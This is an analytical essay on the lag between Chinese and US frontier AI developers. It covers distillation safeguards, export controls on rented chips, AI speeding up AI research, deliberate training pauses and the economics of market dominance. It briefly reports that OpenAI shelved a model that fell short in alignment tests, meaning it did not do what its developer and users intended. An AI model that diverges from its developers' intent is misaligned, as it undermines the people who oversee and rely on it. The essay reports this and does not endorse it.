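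Estimates of the lag depend partly on the method. As scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, developers release models at intervals, so a follower's score usually falls between those of two leading models. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, and GPT-5 Pro, the previous leader, had scored about 150 almost six and a half months before Kimi. Counting from Gemini, as Raschka does, makes Kimi look closer. At the long-run pace of 14 points a year, Epoch AI's average gap of 8 points would equal seven months, not four.

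Benchmarks may also make the followers look closer to the leaders than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by 4 to 6 months on those with public questions, but by 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. Developers can train on tasks that closely resemble public questions. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, a SemiAnalysis report, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) found that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on their chosen tests, but they still preferred Fable for their own work.

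Cloutier and colleagues also found that open models catch up about twice as fast in each new era of AI. An open model took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model, then 4.8 months to match Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of the agent era. But each time, the leaders had already released better models. In the agent era, OpenAI and Anthropic together released a model every 51 days on average.

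The true lag is even longer because the leaders have models they haven't yet released. Cloutier and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have finished training the model behind Fable 5 about 114 days before release. If the delay was the same for Fable 5.1, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro about six months after Anthropic finished training an equally good model. Moonshot presumably also took some time to release its model after training, so the gap between training dates would be smaller.

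The Chinese developers seem to lag US developers by about four to nine months in general ability. That gap is far too short to support Anthropic's 2023 prediction of a permanent lead. But according to Epoch AI, US developers built every model that set a new high on its index from 2023 to the end of 2025.

### A steady lag and a growing gap

Epoch AI thinks the gap in total compute has probably stayed about the same. The gap in training compute has grown, though not dramatically, and the lag has changed little, partly because it depends on the logarithm of the compute gap. In the example above, doubling the gap from tenfold to twentyfold adds about three months to the lag, whether or not the follower uses distillation. If methods improve faster, the same gap produces a shorter lag.

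Distillation also links the follower's progress to the leader's. When Anthropic releases a better model, Moonshot can train on better answers, even if its own compute hasn't changed. The lag then depends partly on how long it takes to collect those answers and train on them.

But the models' abilities can grow further apart even if the lag in months stays the same. If the length of tasks that models can do doubles every 5.5 months, Mozilla's estimated lag of 4.4 months means that the best closed models could do tasks about 1.7 times as long as open ones could. With METR's newer estimate of the doubling time, 3.6 months, the same lag means tasks 2.3 times as long. Epoch AI quotes Zhipu's Tang Jie as saying that the gap between US and Chinese AI may be widening.

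Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from users. This advantage would grow with their customer base. Better models may also speed up the leaders' own research.

### Withheld models and distillation safeguards

A leader can stop distillation completely by keeping its best model private or selling it only to trusted customers. Google did this at first with Gemini 4 Argon. But a model that few people can use brings in little revenue, and a rival may release a similar one. This works best for a developer that can afford to wait for revenue or that gains enough from using the model in its own research.

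Developers can instead try to detect customers who collect answers to train other models. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed Reuters sources who say such safeguards have started to work. Zhipu planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, in November 2026, but missed that date partly because distillation had become harder. It released the smaller GLM-5.4 instead.

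Constantin reports that safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic slowed Moonshot too, and that it began distilling from Google's and Meta's models. OpenAI had accused users linked to Moonshot of trying to extract its models' hidden reasoning, which would be more useful for training another model than the final answers are. Moonshot, Google and Meta did not immediately respond to Reuters. If the report is right, one developer's safeguards mainly lead followers to distill from another developer's model. As long as several companies sell models of similar quality, how much followers can learn depends on the safeguards of the least protected one.

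### The US rule on rented chips

US export controls have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese developers got around the controls by renting chips in other countries. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026), citing The Information, reports that overseas Nvidia chips were crucial to developing Kimi K3.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets this practice. The US Commerce Department's export-control bureau said the rule was meant to stop companies from using remote access to avoid existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. The limit also covers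 companies from Macau and other countries under US arms embargoes.

The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits per operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 15,832 units, so the limit equals about 758 H100s, close to Cornelißen's figure of 750.

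That is very little for training. If each H100 did 400 trillion useful operations a second, 750 of them would need about five months to repeat DeepSeek-R1's training and more than seven to repeat Kimi K2.5's. A developer can't avoid the limit by connecting several small data centres, because the rule counts linked sites together. Unlinked sites could still run experiments or serve customers, but a large training run needs chips that constantly exchange results.

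Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Moonshot can't simply buy the chips through a foreign subsidiary either, because chips for companies with a Chinese parent need a licence wherever the company is based, as BIS (2026) reminded exporters in May. The US has also relaxed some controls. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case review of licence applications for some chips going to China, which the bureau had previously presumed it would refuse.

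People familiar with the matter say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Kimi K4 would then arrive around mid-2027. Moonshot is trying to rent chips in Europe, so it may avoid a complete loss.

A longer interval between releases increases the average lag even if each new model is as competitive as the last. Suppose Moonshot always releases a model two months behind the leaders. The lag then grows by a day every day until the next release, as Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro did when it rose from 64 days to 93. If Moonshot releases a model every six months, the lag rises from two months to eight and averages five. If it releases one every year, the lag rises to 14 months and averages eight. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, suggests that Chinese models could fall up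 to nine months behind. Other developers' releases would keep the group's lag lower than Moonshot's, unless the rule slowed all of them.

### DeepSeek's trouble with Huawei's chips

DeepSeek seems to have had serious trouble with Chinese chips, the obvious replacement for Nvidia's. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had failed to complete a successful training run for R2, the planned successor to R1, on Huawei's Ascend chips. According to the newspaper's unnamed sources, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's for inference. The problems delayed a release planned for May. DeepSeek hasn't published its own account, so the story rests on these sources.

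DeepSeek's later releases are consistent with a delay. It put out updates to its existing models, V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December, but not R2. Epoch AI estimates that V3.2 had taken 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations in total, only about a quarter more than the March version of V3. DeepSeek was improving an old base model, much as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

DeepSeek lost its lead among Chinese open-weight developers because of the delay. Its R1 update from May 2025 scored 142.2 on Epoch AI's index. Alibaba's Qwen3 reached 145.8 in July, a gap equal to about three months of progress at the frontier. DeepSeek caught up more than four months later, when V3.2 scored 146.5. But *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) includes no DeepSeek model among its four key open-weight releases for 2026, of which three are from Zhipu and one is from Moonshot.

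DeepSeek survived a failed run, even with little compute to spare, because it could return to Nvidia chips and already had a good base model. A developer that had lost access to both Nvidia chips and rented capacity could still have improved its existing base model, but would have had nowhere suitable to train the next one. Chinese chips may have improved since. Zhipu has partly switched on a data centre that uses them, but it hasn't yet shown that it can train a frontier model there.

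### Cheap models and the leaders' prices

Followers can hurt the leaders without overtaking them, by offering similar performance at a lower price. In September 2026, Mozilla found that the best open model scored two points below Claude Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis's index, at 30% of Claude Fable 5's list price. The saving per task could differ, because some models use more tokens for the same work.

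Suppose a company spends $100,000 a month on Fable, and 60% of that is for routine work that an open model can do equally well. If it switches that work to an open model at 30% of the price, it pays $18,000 instead of $60,000. Anthropic loses the $60,000 unless it lowers its price or offers a cheaper model. Customers can also use the threat of switching to negotiate a discount.

Open models are already heavily used. Fireworks, a company that runs them for customers, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to Cloutier and colleagues. That is twice what OpenAI's service for software developers handled at the end of March 2026, though OpenAI's volume has probably grown since. Cloutier and colleagues also describe a fear among investors that models will become interchangeable goods with thin profit margins.

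The leaders' accounts don't yet show that happening. Lower prices and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in the third quarter, only 3.5% of its revenue, and some of that pressure surely came from OpenAI and Google. Interconnects suggests this is because open models make a task much cheaper once they can do it, while the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. On this view, a leader can charge high prices for a new ability for only a few months before it becomes cheap. If the leader's progress slowed, followers would catch up and most of its products would face low-priced competition at the same time.

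Low prices also hurt the followers. Anyone can run an open-weight model and sell access to it, so its developer can't charge much more than the cost of running it. The Chinese developers earn far less than OpenAI and Anthropic, which leaves them less to spend on the next model. Alibaba already keeps its best models closed. If other developers do the same to earn more, the leaders will face less pressure to keep prices low.

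## AI that does AI research, and the value of a few weeks' lead

Followers have kept up so far by copying the leaders and by waiting for better methods to make a small budget go further. Both would become harder if AI models did the research. A developer with the best unreleased model and the most chips could use thousands of copies of that model as researchers, improve it faster than rivals could improve theirs, and use the improved version for the next round of research. It could keep the model and the results private, so rivals would have nothing to distil. The leaders' advantage, which didn't grow between 2024 and 2026, might then start to grow.

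This argument holds only if AI speeds up research a great deal, a shortage of compute for experiments doesn't slow that research down, and rivals can't copy the results in time.

### How a lead would compound

Suppose we measure progress in months of work at the leader's present pace, and a developer's pace doubles with every 12 months of progress. A follower starts three months of progress behind, has as many chips as the leader, and learns nothing from the leader.

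| Time from now | Leader's progress | Follower's progress | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | –3 | 3 |
| 6 months | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 12 months | 20 | 12 | 8 |

The gap in ability almost triples in a year, but the follower still reaches each of the leader's earlier levels about 3.3 months after the leader did, because it follows the same path at the same speed. The lag in months grows only if the leader has another advantage, such as more compute. The formula can describe only the early stage, because it gives infinite speed after about 17 months.

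Automation would make that advantage much larger. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of better methods is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

A follower with as many human researchers as the leader but a tenth of the compute would find better methods about 35% as fast (0.1^0.45). If AI models did all the research, the amount of research labour would also depend on compute. The follower would then have a tenth of the leader's labour as well as a tenth of its compute, and would find better methods 10% as fast.

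### Is AI already speeding up research?

The best evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from Anthropic, which gave METR access to internal data and staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the finding that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI is probably responsible for most of the increase.

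Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the overall pace of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' output. She works at METR but had no part in the study. Suppose larger training runs and better methods each used to make models three times better a year, for a ninefold total gain. Progress at twice that pace would be 81-fold a year. If training runs still contribute only threefold, methods have to contribute 27-fold, which is three times their old pace (27 = 3³). Cotra assumes that labour and compute matter equally in finding methods, so tripling the pace with the same compute takes nine times the labour. She puts the required uplift at roughly tenfold, because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally estimate twelvefold.

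An uplift that large is possible only if AI speeds up nearly everything researchers do. If coding takes half of their time and becomes instant, they get at most twice as much done. Current models are much better at coding than at judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the METR study behind the 3.6-month doubling time, found that half the time, public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours' work if the answers were checkable. If the doubling continues at that rate, models would manage a month of full-time work by about September 2027. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Choosing what to investigate next is similar work, and it takes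 a long time to confirm that a choice was right.

Tadepalli disputes how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI. METR attributed about 80% to it, but a company whose researchers become more productive has reason to give them more chips, and the extra chips also speed up research. After accounting for those chips, Tadepalli puts AI's share at under half. That fits Greenblatt's formula. If labour and compute grow by the same factor, the formula attributes 55% of the gain to labour, and 55% of 80% is 44%. The dispute matters less for competition between developers, because Anthropic bought the chips with money from customers and investors, so a rich developer benefits under either explanation.

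Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations anyway.

Google's evidence pointed the other way, at least until recently. In its October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. If AI did the other 12% alone and people took as long as before on the rest, the work would go only 1.14 times as fast. Google attributed Argon's unusually high score to more compute and a bigger organisational effort.

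A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, told the Financial Times that AI's help had been a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) lists designing models, tuning settings, generating training data and debugging among the tasks AI helped with. Kavukcuoglu may have been referring to the models adapted from Argon, and AI could well help with such adaptations without doing much to speed up the search for a better base model. He was also promoting a run of successful releases, whereas the October report includes measurements, so the report deserves more weight.

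Anthropic and Google may be measuring different things. But if AI really has helped Anthropic's research more than Google's, a developer that is good at building coding agents benefits both from selling them and from using them in its own research.

### Compute for experiments

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better methods have accounted for most of the growth in models' abilities in recent years. He also says that compute is still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which seems to conflict with the first claim.

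They are consistent if compute matters mainly for finding the methods. Kaplan reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, while Epoch AI estimates that xAI's older and weaker Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶. At $2 per chip-hour and 400 trillion useful operations a second, 10²⁶ operations cost about $140 million. That is 1.4% of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter, and experiments can use far more compute than a training run of that size.

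AI systems doing research would also need chips for their experiments. In Greenblatt's formula, ten times the labour with the same compute gives only 3.5 times the progress. If every idea needs a fixed amount of testing and the chips are already busy, extra labour adds nothing. Mowshowitz notes that METR saw no such bottleneck at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted that analysis.

Some methods also help only in large training runs, so a developer can't find or exploit them just by thinking harder. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a design that saves 10% in a small run and makes a very large one four times as efficient. If past progress depended on runs getting bigger, progress would slow once they stopped growing. Davidson thinks the effect is small, because companies probably measure their progress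 every few months, and runs don't grow much in that time. Such methods still favour the leader over a follower with a tenth of the compute, which may see little benefit even after copying them.

A shortage of compute therefore makes runaway progress less likely but doesn't help followers much, since they have even less compute for their own experiments.

### Whether rivals could copy in time

A developer that doesn't sell its best model can still earn money from its previous one and use the better one for research. Mowshowitz argues that this already hides some of the acceleration, because the public models alone are consistent with a single jump in progress and an otherwise unchanged pace, but the internal models are not. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently thinks its methods are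 worth hiding.

AI developers have struggled to keep their methods secret, as the spread of reasoning models and the steady movement of staff between companies showed. But faster research would make even quick copying less useful. If a rival needs four months to reproduce a method and the leader is working at twice the old pace, the leader makes what used to be eight months' progress in that time.

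Theft could still wipe out a lead overnight. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that slower progress in the US would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse methods to steal. By the same reasoning, a US leader that speeds up without guarding its secrets also speeds up its followers. Using AI systems to do research might help it keep those secrets, since they can't take jobs at a rival, although people would still know a great deal about what the systems had found.

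### Three deliberate delays

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic deliberately gave up time, which provides a rough test of the value of a few weeks' lead.

OpenAI paused training for 11 days after a security incident. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developer and users intend. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, so customers waited about two to six weeks longer for a new flagship. OpenAI's revenue was still growing, and its best public model was still level with Anthropic's at the end of that month.

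Anthropic announced on 30 November, in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It did so mainly to improve the model's alignment and to better protect its weights (the model's parameters) from theft. No incident prompted the decision, according to the passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable.

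Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagreed. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect.

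The estimate is so low because Anthropic's staff can keep testing ideas with existing models, and the run that starts in January can use what they find. By Lifland's figure, Anthropic makes up about 94% of the lost time.

The 14-day wait has more effect, despite being shorter, because it applies to every new model. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, dismisses it as hopelessly inadequate and supposes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach a critical level. Six 14-day waits would delay research by 12 weeks if it stopped each time, but Gould and Bostock (2026) point out in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The table compares these measures with a proposal in Larsen and Dean (2026), *Pacing AI via Compute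 Reallocation*, to limit the share of compute that developers may use to make models more capable.

| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
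| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research | An "intelligence explosion" | about a year | Larsen and Dean |

Lifland agrees with Gould and Bostock, but this is weak confirmation because both analyses used the AI Futures Project's model. That model also assumes that advances in AI will soon speed up further AI research, which is the point in dispute.

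Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because Lifland is asking when dangerous AI will arrive, while Amodei is thinking of Anthropic's place among its rivals. If Anthropic's lead were three months, a six-week delay in releasing its next model could use up almost half of it, unless the later start made the model better. As in the earlier example of a run that finishes 40 days late, rivals' models could by the end of the delay do tasks about 1.3 times as long as they could at the start.

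### A delay compared with a failed run

A six-week delay and a failed run that wastes 40 days set a release back about as long, but the failed run does much more harm because the developer also loses the computing work done in those 40 days, worth $192 million in the earlier example. A developer that chooses to delay can use the same chips to run experiments or serve customers. Anthropic had been paying high prices for short-term compute only weeks before, so its delay may even have saved it money.

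The developer also starts a delayed run with better methods. At the rates of progress given earlier, a run that starts six weeks later needs 12% to 19% less compute for the same result. A team that resumes from a checkpoint misses most of that reduction. It also learns of its delay only after losing the time, when it may already have promised customers a release date.

How much a pause slows progress depends mostly on whether research stops along with training. If OpenAI's 11-day pause halted its experiments as well as its training runs, it may have slowed progress more than Anthropic's six-week pause did.

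### Why developers are afraid to wait

In the example of compounding progress, suppose the leader stops all research for six weeks at the start. A year later it has made 16 months' worth of progress instead of 20, so the six-week pause has lost it four months' worth. A developer that believes in this kind of growth will be very reluctant to stop, especially when its models become powerful enough to be dangerous.

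In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Each developer might prefer that everyone waited six weeks, but a developer that waited alone would give its rivals time to gain on it. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing down together.

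The delays of 2026 show that developers can resist this pressure. But Anthropic chose a form of delay that let research continue, and announced it days after raising $81.3 billion. A developer that was short of money or falling behind would find the same choice harder.

Amodei also argues that a leader can push its rivals to be careful, because good researchers prefer responsible employers and rivals then copy the practices that attract them. He concedes that this still works to some extent for a company that is behind, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes the latter concession as an argument against racing, since Anthropic's rivals copy its speed as well as its precautions.

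### Proposals for shared limits

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers adopt common limits on how capable their models may become, and cross each limit only after reaching a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. He would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a pretrained model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's uncertainty about the next token is, on average, the same as if there were ten equally likely options.

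Pachocki began by publishing OpenAI's own perplexity figures. He admitted that they give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Kaplan responded with Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but warned that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also warned that relying on it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which it doesn't measure. OpenAI's history supports him. If it built its flagship models on GPT-4o for 18 months, the perplexity of the underlying pretrained model hardly changed while the flagship models' abilities improved greatly.

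Amodei wants a law requiring every US frontier developer to wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. If they all waited equally long, none would fall behind the others, though the waits would be hard to enforce inside a company.

Larsen and Dean's cap would be easier to check, because independent auditors could verify how each developer used its chips. In their example, a developer spends 64% of its compute on making models more capable. Under a 15% cap, it would have to move most of those chips to safety research or to customers. The leader would keep its advantage, since 15% of a large fleet is more than 15% of a small one. But to expand its capabilities research beyond that, it would have to buy more chips for other uses too.

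A limit that binds only US companies can't last much longer than their lead over China, which Amodei puts at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. He thinks export controls can help protect that lead. Lifland believes making advanced AI safe would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the lead would allow, so he wants the US to pause first and then negotiate a slowdown with China.

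## What economics predicts: one winner, or a lead that changes hands

Developers are afraid to wait because a small lead might grow. *Investment and market dominance* (Athey and Schmutzler, 2001) gives computer operating systems as a market where leaders tend to pull away, and semiconductors and aircraft as markets where followers have sometimes spent heavily and taken the lead. Different economic theories can explain these outcomes, so what happens in AI depends on which theory's conditions the developers meet.

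### Whether one developer would be cheaper than several

In a natural monopoly, one firm can serve the whole market more cheaply than several. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, give the formal condition as

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

where C is the cost of producing a given quantity, and Q₁ and Q₂ are the quantities that two separate firms would produce. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and $5 billion to run for everyone who wants it. One developer would spend $6 billion in total. Two developers sharing the customers would spend $7 billion, because each would need its own model.

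This is an example of economies of scale, which exist when the average cost of a product falls as a firm makes more of it. AI also has economies of scope, meaning one firm can make several products more cheaply than separate firms could. The same model can edit text, plan a holiday and find errors in code, so its developer doesn't have to pretrain a new one for each job.

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) argues that these economies could concentrate the market. The cost of a frontier model was rising so fast that a market of any given size could support fewer and fewer developers. But the market was growing too, and Korinek and Vipra were unsure whether costs or expected profits would grow faster. So far revenue has grown faster than spending on compute, at least for Anthropic.

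Goldstein and Salib think the fixed costs are too small to exclude competitors. In their example, a developer spends $1 billion on training and $5 billion on serving customers, and receives over $10 billion. The example leaves out the cost of experiments. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about $6.5 billion on compute that didn't serve customers. After paying to serve customers, it had $13.9 billion of revenue left, enough for about two research programmes of that size before paying any staff. With OpenAI's revenue added, the market could perhaps have supported three or four such programmes, which is too many for a natural monopoly in practice but still very few.

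A single firm is also cheaper than several only while it has room for more customers. Goldstein and Salib compare AI to a factory that makes ping-pong balls. If the factory is full, a second firm may be able to build the next factory just as cheaply. Anthropic was in this position in the spring of 2026, when it ran short of chips.

Goldstein and Salib's best argument is that the cost of matching an existing model falls quickly. They imagine a railway industry in which the cost of laying track halves every eight months. After two years, a competitor could build a parallel line for an eighth of the original price. The first railway would have only a temporary monopoly on the route.

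### Fierce price competition can come before a monopoly

In November 2024, Korinek and Vipra described a very competitive market. A year earlier, OpenAI's GPT-4 had been well ahead of every other model. By the time they wrote, 16 developers had passed the original GPT-4, and users who compared anonymous answers preferred OpenAI's best model to Google's only about 55% of the time. Many observers thought prices barely covered the cost of running the models.

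In Bertrand competition, firms that sell nearly identical products undercut each other until the price equals the cost of supplying one more unit. Customers benefit, but no firm earns back its fixed costs.

A price war like this can end in monopoly. Korinek and Vipra point out that many digital platforms lost money for years before most gave up, leaving one or a few survivors that could charge much more. Part of the reason was market tipping, in which a firm's small advantage attracts customers, who add to that advantage until nearly everyone uses the same firm. The low prices of 2024 were therefore compatible with either lasting competition or a later monopoly.

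Bertrand competition no longer describes the leaders well. Anthropic's prices in the first half of 2026 were well above the cost of serving its customers. Customers evidently don't see models as interchangeable and are willing to pay for the differences. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar test scores, yet handled under 30% of the tokens on OpenRouter.

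Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) estimate in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* that the price of any given level of AI ability still falls by about 70% a year. Developers rarely cut the price of an existing model, so nearly all of the decline comes from new models that offer more for the money.

### User data and network effects

A product has network effects if each new user makes it more valuable to the others. Facebook is useful because other people are on it, but one ChatGPT user gains little when another joins. Korinek and Vipra therefore expect network effects to matter much less for AI than for social media.

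User data could have a similar effect, though. A popular model gives its developer more conversations to learn from, which may improve the next model and attract more users. The legal scholar Tejas Narechania has argued that the first developer in a market gets this data before any rival.

The value of an early start depends on how quickly the benefit of extra data shrinks. Suppose a model's quality rises by one point each time its developer doubles the amount of data. A leader with 100 million conversations needs another 100 million to gain a point, while a follower with 10 million needs only 10 million more. Korinek and Vipra cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that followers can benefit more than leaders from new data if its value declines fast enough.

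Goldstein and Salib think user data has become unimportant. Since reasoning models appeared, developers have improved their models largely through reinforcement learning on tasks their engineers build, and a developer doesn't need many users to build good tasks. This argument is convincing for mathematics and much of coding, where a program can check the answer, but less so for work that is hard to check, where customers' reactions may be the best evidence of quality. As developers move into such work, a large customer base could become more useful than it was in 2025.

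### How easily customers leave

Switching costs are the money, time and trouble it takes to change suppliers. For a programmer who buys models through OpenRouter, they are close to zero, because changing models means editing one line of text. They are higher for a company that has tested one model thoroughly and built its procedures around it. People who pay a flat monthly fee for a chatbot have little reason to pay for a second one.

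Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025. But most of those firms still used a single model for over 90% of their work, which suggests that they were mainly trying out the others.

A firm that relies on one model can still replace it, and many do. Zhang and colleagues followed every model sold on OpenRouter from 2024 to 2026. After customers had about a month to adopt it, a typical frontier model lost half of its share of revenue in 12 weeks and 96% in a year. About four-fifths of the lost share went to newer models from other developers, and a tenth to a third went to the developer's own newer models, depending on how closely its models substitute for one another.

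Not all customers move this quickly:

| Use | Time for a frontier model to lose half its share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Programming | 9 weeks |
| Role-play | about 7 months |
| Translation | no decline |

A model can lose market share without losing much revenue. The market on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier model's first year, so the median model still on sale a year later earned only 8% less than before, although its developer missed out on the growth.

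This seems to conflict with Demirer and colleagues' finding that a new Claude Sonnet model from Anthropic mostly took customers from older Sonnet models and had little effect on rivals. The results may differ because Demirer and colleagues looked at the period soon after a release, while Zhang and colleagues followed models for a year. Loyal customers might upgrade immediately, while others leave over the following months. Both studies probably understate how loyal customers are on average, because OpenRouter attracts people who want to be able to switch.

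Switching costs don't always protect the leader. Athey and Schmutzler discuss a model by the economists Alan Beggs and Paul Klemperer in which each firm charges all its customers the same price. Suppose the leader has 90 loyal customers and the follower has 10. If each cuts its price by $1 to attract newcomers, the leader gives up $90 from existing customers and the follower only $10. So the follower has more reason to cut its price, and it wins a larger share of new customers. In a market growing as fast as AI, new customers soon outnumber old ones. The effect is weaker if the leader can offer a discount to newcomers alone.

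The value of arriving early depends on how readily customers move to a later model. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) represents that value with a number, κ. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds of winning the market by e^κ. If one of two otherwise equal developers has a three-month head start, it wins 57% of the time when κ is 0.1 and 95% of the time when κ is 1.

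### Whether the incumbent tries harder

In 1982, the economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery gave a reason to expect a leader that can outspend its rivals to do so. Suppose a monopolist earns $100 million a year, and a new invention would let a challenger enter the market, after which each firm would earn $40 million a year. The challenger gains $40 million a year by getting the invention first. The monopolist gains $60 million a year by getting it first, because it keeps earning $100 million instead of $40 million. If the firm that spends more always wins, the monopolist will outbid the challenger and remain a monopolist. The argument holds whenever a monopoly earns more than two competing firms combined.

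Reinganum (1983), in *Uncertain innovation and the persistence of monopoly*, got the opposite result by assuming that success is uncertain and that spending more only makes early success more likely. Suppose the old product earns the monopolist $60 million a year, and a new one would earn $100 million and make the old one worthless. Getting the invention a year sooner is worth $100 million to a successful challenger but only $40 million to the monopolist, which gives up the $60 million it was already earning. The monopolist still wants to avoid defeat, but it has less reason to hurry. Reinganum (1984), in a reply to Gilbert and Newbery, concluded that the incumbent invests less than the challenger and wins less than half the time.

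Economists call this the replacement effect, after an argument Kenneth Arrow made in 1962. *Competition and Sequential Research and Development* (2025) notes that an incumbent's wish to keep entrants out is strongest when the new product is a modest improvement. Incumbents would therefore be expected to compete hardest for small improvements, and challengers to do better at breakthroughs.

The American telephone company AT&T is an example of the replacement effect. Corrigan (2025) writes in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* that AT&T's research laboratory invented the answering machine and the speakerphone, but the company kept them off the market because it feared they would harm its business. Google's delay in releasing its early chatbot may be another example.

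The replacement effect should be much weaker for a company that sells mainly AI models. If OpenAI delayed a new model to protect sales of its current one, rivals would soon take most of those sales anyway, by Zhang and colleagues' estimates. OpenAI would gain little by waiting, so it has almost as much reason as a challenger to release a better model.

Another reason Gilbert and Newbery's argument fits AI poorly is that it assumes the highest spender is certain to win, which the failed runs at OpenAI and Meta contradict. AI developers also compete for a new prize every few months, whereas a patent race has one prize.

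An incumbent can also buy a share in a rival's innovation. Salant (1982) pointed out in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* that if the winner can sell its patent, the firm that is best at research should win the race and then make a deal with the incumbent. Microsoft did something similar with OpenAI, as did Amazon with Anthropic. Each invested in the developer and sold its models to its own cloud customers, gaining from the new technology without having to build the best model itself.

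### When gaps widen and when they close

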